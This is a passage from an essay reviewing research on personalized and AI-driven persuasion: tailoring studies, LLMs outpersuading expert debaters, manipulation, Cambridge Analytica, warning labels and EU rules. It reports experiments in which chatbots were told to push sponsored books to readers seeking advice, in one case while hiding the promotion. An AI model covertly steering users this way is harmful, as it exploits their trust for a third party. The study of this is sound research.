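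Their point about demographics is less convincing. GPT-4 worked from demographic details in the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, as did the writers in the donation study where tailoring raised more money. Hackenburg and Margetts also cite work by Tappin and others in which targeting by demographic and political attributes beat other strategies on some issues. Tappin's team tested messages on people in advance and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best for each group. This suggests that good evidence about what persuades a group may matter more than whether the data count as psychological.

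In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), Teeny and Matz set out what "when" might depend on. They review the research and offer a framework for classifying it, which Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) explains in four categories:

- the source of the personal data, such as a questionnaire, a digital footprint or a chat history
- the type of information, which may be demographic, behavioural or psychological
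- the complexity of the tailoring, from a single trait to a combination of many
- the delivery, including the medium, whether the message is interactive and whether it is repeated

According to Kellogg Insight, tailoring is expected to become more effective with more precise information about a person's values and preferences. Its example is an advertiser who offers a science-fiction fan a fantasy film because the genres seem close, not knowing that the fan can't stand dragons and elves.

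If the framework explains the conflicting results, studies in the same categories should tend to agree. The table sorts the experiments that compared tailored with generic messages, including Study 4 of Matz and colleagues.

| Experiment | Source and type of information | Complexity | Delivery | Tailored compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | self-reported demographics and politics | 1 to 9 facts | one text | 1.4 points lower, within chance |
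| Argyle and colleagues | self-reported demographics and politics | several facts | one text | no clear difference |
| Caffier and colleagues, Study 1 | self-reported demographics, politics, religiosity | 4 facts | one short post | no clear difference |
| Caffier and colleagues, Study 2 | self-reported demographics, politics, religiosity | 4 facts | one short post | 2.6% more of the bonus |
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | personality test | 1 trait | one text | $58 more |
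| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | personality test | 1 trait | one text | no reliable difference |

The four categories don't account for much of this variation. The two donation studies are identical on all four but had different results. The same is true of the ads for Rome and for sneakers, and of the four issues in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, where the gap between matched and generic messages ranged from +1.65 to −4.65 points. These differences may come from the subject of the message, the strength of the generic message, or chance. The categories don't cover any of these, or the distinction between a rating, an attitude and a payment. They are still useful for finding gaps. For instance, none of these experiments included tailored messages that a person received repeatedly.

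Tailoring almost certainly works under some conditions, but that claim is hard to refute unless someone names the conditions beforehand. If tailoring to a few demographic facts fails, its defenders can say that the data were too thin, and if tailoring to a lot of personal information fails, they can say that it felt invasive, a risk that Kellogg Insight mentions. Argyle and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who finds that another form of tailoring works should explain why it differs from the common forms that didn't, because existing theories of persuasion predict no such difference.

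Researchers could fairly test Teeny and Matz's preference for psychological data by randomly assigning people to a generic message, one tailored to demographics or one tailored to personality. The same model would write all the messages on the same issues, and researchers would measure opinions before and after. They would state in advance how large an advantage they expected from the personality data. If the personality messages then failed to beat the generic ones by that margin across several issues, there would be good reason to doubt Teeny and Matz's preference.

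For now, Kellogg Insight's summary that individualized messages perform better than generic ones is too strong. Two teams, Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, ran larger experiments on attitudes and found no advantage for individualized messages. The Kellogg Insight article also says that AI is currently more useful for targeting people with ads than for personalizing messages, which fits the evidence better.

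### The volume of information

LLMs' general persuasive skill has improved a great deal since the GPT-4 experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that LLMs and humans were equally persuasive on average. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, and most were for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

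Newer models are well ahead of human persuaders. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 6.0 points further than these debaters did. After 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, it still led by 4.1 points.

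The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits, the AI did about as well as the debaters, with a range of uncertainty from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to the amount of information the AI could supply. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. The comparison across groups is correlational, and the restriction changed the speed and length of replies as well as the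 number of claims. Long, fast replies may also have left people less time to think of objections.

The experiments did not compare conversations with and without tailoring, and any chatbot tailors its replies in the sense that it responds to what the other person writes. But the restricted AI could respond too, and its conversations lasted just as many turns, yet it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, so responsiveness alone was not enough to produce the lead. The human persuaders did not gain from focusing on the individual either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by information.

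A general strategy also worked for donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the model to persuade everybody the same way, by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

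These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making many claims may be persuasive because each additional argument raises the chance that listeners will hear the one they are most receptive to. If so, people do differ in what persuades them, as Matz's research assumes, but predicting which argument will work matters less when an AI can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

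## Manipulation, elections and epistemic security

Matz has argued since 2017 that psychological targeting can help people as well as harm them. She and her co-authors say it can be used to encourage people to live healthily, save money, get vaccinated or vote, but also to spread disinformation, encourage compulsive buying and manipulate political preferences. The method is the same in every case, so judging a campaign requires a way to tell manipulation from persuasion.

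Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, discuss psychological profiling in elections alongside ads aimed at vulnerable teenagers. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They consider the harm to people's autonomy more serious than any financial loss.

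Some philosophers object that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A guilt trip can work even when its target recognizes it. On this view, manipulators are people who don't care whether they are giving the other person good reasons.

### A casino, a self-help book and a speech about loyalty

In their 2017 paper, Matz and her colleagues warned that online casinos could aim ads at people with traits linked to pathological gambling. Such a campaign would be covert, but it would be wrong mainly because it exploits a weakness, which secrecy makes easier. If the casino told people that they were seeing the ad because they seemed impulsive, the ad would still work on the same weakness. An accurate offer of free bets could do as much damage as a false one. The campaign would be wrong even if the casino meant no harm and only wanted revenue, without caring whether it came from addiction.

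The same paper suggested that a campaign could direct highly neurotic people with early signs of depression to professional advice or self-help books. This sender also uses a secret profile to target a vulnerability, but is trying to reduce it. The good aim makes the message hard to call exploitative, but it doesn't justify the profile, because the recipients never agreed to let a stranger estimate their mental health. The estimates would often be wrong, and someone selling a useless cure could use the same list. A service that asked for permission first would solve the consent problem, but it would miss people who don't respond.

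The climate speeches in the 2024 study are a milder case. A person who values loyalty hears that climate action is a matter of loyalty, which isn't a weakness to exploit, and the listener can inspect the argument and reject it. If the argument is sound and the politician means it, this is ordinary persuasion, even if the politician should not have had the profile. It becomes deceptive if the politician promises other voters something incompatible. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes the risk that no opponent can challenge such a promise when only the sender and one recipient know of it.

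Secretly profiling people can therefore wrong them without making the message manipulative, and a rule that required only openness would still let the casino advertise.

Newer devices could make profiling harder to notice. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. But in those conversations it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the data alone may not explain the difference.

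### From a personality score to a vote

The argument that psychological targeting endangers elections has four premises:

1. Campaigns can infer people's traits cheaply and without their consent.
2. Messages matched to those traits persuade more.
3. The gain survives in real campaigns and changes votes.
4. Existing defences fail.

Software can infer people's traits from their digital footprints at low cost, but only with modest accuracy. Messages matched to those traits often work better than mismatched ones, but they have no consistent advantage over good generic messages.

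The best evidence that targeting could help a real campaign comes from the 2023 study by Tappin's team, summarized in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers first tested video ads about a US immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They then showed more than 5,000 people either a randomly chosen ad, the ad that had performed best overall, or an ad picked for them by a model trained on the first results.

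Choosing each person's ad by one attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. Adding further attributes, such as age or moral values, brought no more benefit. The gain varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

The result supports targeting but gives campaigns little reason to build detailed psychological profiles. Even simple targeting required a large trial beforehand. David Rand, a co-author of the study, points out that a company can see whether people bought its product and adjust its ads, while a campaign has much less reliable information about attitudes and votes.

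Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that made psychological targeting notorious, claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), told Parliament that this was apparently an exaggeration. The academic Aleksandr Kogan built a Facebook personality quiz that about 300,000 people used. It also collected their friends' data, affecting up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan's company used Likes to estimate people's personalities and supplied data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica's parent company.

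The investigators seized 700 terabytes of material. They found that the software was mostly off-the-shelf, and that staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried about their leaders' public claims. The ICO judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data hadn't been used to build the models. It suspected that the 2016 US presidential campaign had used some of the data, but it couldn't establish whether Kogan's data had shaped any particular part of a campaign. It also found that the company took no part in Britain's EU referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries, although many accounts still link the two.

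The ICO investigated how the company handled data, not whether its ads changed votes. The affair shows that a company can profile millions of people without their consent, but it is not evidence that the profiles worked.

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studied actual voting. About 13,500 Americans used an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 presidential election, and the researchers compared the ad data with official turnout records. They looked for ads that discouraged likely opponents from voting, for instance by urging a boycott or giving false information. Turnout was about 1.9 percentage points lower among people who had seen such ads than among similar people who hadn't.

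Kim and colleagues balanced the two groups on 35 characteristics, but they did not assign the ads at random. They argue that people don't choose which ads they see, but Facebook's system does choose who sees each ad, as it did in the 2017 experiments. It may have shown these ads to people who were already less likely to vote.

Russia's Internet Research Agency reached Black voters on Facebook without needing personality scores. It selected interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." in the site's advertising tool, much as Matz's team had selected "Stargate" to reach introverts.

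Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can still swing close elections. They estimate that tailoring political ads to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw them. But they measured only perceived persuasiveness, counting people as persuaded when their rating of an ad passed the middle of a five-point scale.

Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In most experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. He describes one study, run during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland, in which AI conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, but a campaign would still have to get voters to start the conversation. He also cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods. At those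 prices, the same budget would persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters with an LLM. Rival campaigns can buy the same advantage, though, and the estimate doesn't measure what a psychological profile would add.

### Warnings and labels

After their pilot, the researchers tested pop-up warnings in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. Each participant read five political ads that didn't match their level of openness, five that matched it, and five that matched it and came with a warning. In the later studies, the researchers warned people that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Participants found the matching ads more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in persuasiveness.

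This is good evidence against that particular warning. But people have no reason to think an ad is false just because it was written to suit their taste, so they may have seen nothing to correct. A warning that an ad hides a relevant fact, or contradicts what the party tells other voters, might work better.

Labelling text as AI-written has also had little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points, with a range of uncertainty from 1.7 points lower to 2.0 higher.

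The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than an ordinary notice would be. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers weren't wrong to trust them. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Matz's 2024 disclosure test had similar results, though it was too small to be conclusive.

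Disclosure also did little to stop a chatbot from steering shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

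| How readers chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

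Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. When they did, the warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Hiding the promotion made it harder to notice but also much less effective.

The stakes were low, since more than 60% of the readers preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. But this is a clearer case of manipulation than most personality-matched ads, because people asked for advice and got a sales pitch. Exploiting their trust did not require a psychological profile.

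### Shared reality and the missing record

Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, recognise and share reliable information and to base decisions on it. Personalized persuasion could weaken it without changing any election result. In their 2024 paper, Matz and her co-authors worry that people will lose a shared reality if an LLM tailors the ads, news and speeches each of them sees. They also warn that auditors will find it nearly impossible to reconstruct what a particular person saw.

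Differences in emphasis alone don't destroy a shared reality. A voter who hears a climate speech about fairness and another who hears one about loyalty can still discuss the same policy. This would be harder if the speeches contained different facts or promises, or if most of what the voters read was personalized. Matz's experiments didn't test either situation.

The worry about auditing is easier to act on. An advertiser or platform can store each tailored message with the prompt that produced it, and another LLM could then search millions of messages for contradictory promises. The main obstacle is that outsiders have no access to these records. Salvi and colleagues similarly argue that auditors can't properly examine shopping chatbots without the system's objectives, constraints and logs. A legal duty to keep these records would address much of the concern about ads, but it would create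 a privacy problem if applied to private conversations with chatbots.

*The Basic B**** Effect*, a later study by Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), seems to raise the opposite worry, that AI will make people too similar. It examined AI agents that choose on people's behalf, using 110,000 decisions by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow pages. GPT-4o repeatedly picked between two pages that a user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized one received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts.

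Both agents favoured popular pages more than random picks from the same pairs did, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. The personalized agent reduced the variety of topics more, by 0.31 compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. These shifts are small, and the agents were choosing among pages the user already liked.

The second experiment compared agents' choices with those of 348 participants, who picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. The generic agent's picks were far more mainstream than the participants' but also more varied. The personalized agent, which had a summary of the participant's ChatGPT history, picked items that were less popular and more similar to one another than the participant's own picks.

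Generic agents draw everyone towards the same popular things, but personalized agents can move people apart while narrowing what each of them sees, which is closer to losing a shared reality. Both effects could occur at once if an AI gave every voter a different argument for the same famous candidate. However, the study measured only tastes, and a taste in films is a poor guide to beliefs about facts. According to Columbia Business School, Matz suggests making diversity a goal in the design of agents, for example by adding some randomness to their choices.

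### Regulating senders, platforms and data

Because nobody can check every tailored message, Matz and her co-authors propose regulating advertisers and platforms instead. A regulator would judge whether an account's messages, taken together, meet a standard of truthfulness. This could catch a party that makes contradictory promises, but it would not stop a casino whose ads are all true. The researchers expect that without broader oversight, there would be an arms race between auditing software and the people trying to evade it.

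In *Mindmasters*, Matz argues that control over the personal data used for targeting is of little use to people if they have to read and manage all the privacy terms on their own. She favours defaults that protect privacy unless a person opts out of that protection, and techniques that let a company's software learn from data that stay on a person's phone. She also supports data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and whose managers must act in the members' interest.

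These proposals would directly address the secret profiles behind both the casino ads and the self-help campaign. But cooperatives need enough members to bargain with large platforms, and most people have little reason to join a small one. Control over stored data would do nothing about a chatbot that learns about people as they talk to it, or one that persuades everybody with the same large number of facts. If most of AI's persuasive power comes from general skill, data rules won't affect most of it.

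Since October 2025, a European Union regulation has allowed advertisers to target online political ads using personal data only if they collected the data from the person concerned and got explicit, separate consent for that purpose. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or political opinions, and requires political ads to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and discloses any targeting. A campaign in the EU could not lawfully repeat what Kogan did with the data of people's friends, but it could still tailor ads to the personality of voters who had agreed, because personality is not in itself one of the sensitive categories.

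The EU's AI Act covers commercial as well as political uses. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it. For text, this duty covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

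Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers harmful systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it does not list impulsiveness. To stop an AI system that aimed casino ads at impulsive people, a regulator would probably have to show that its techniques were manipulative or deceptive, which is difficult if every ad is true.
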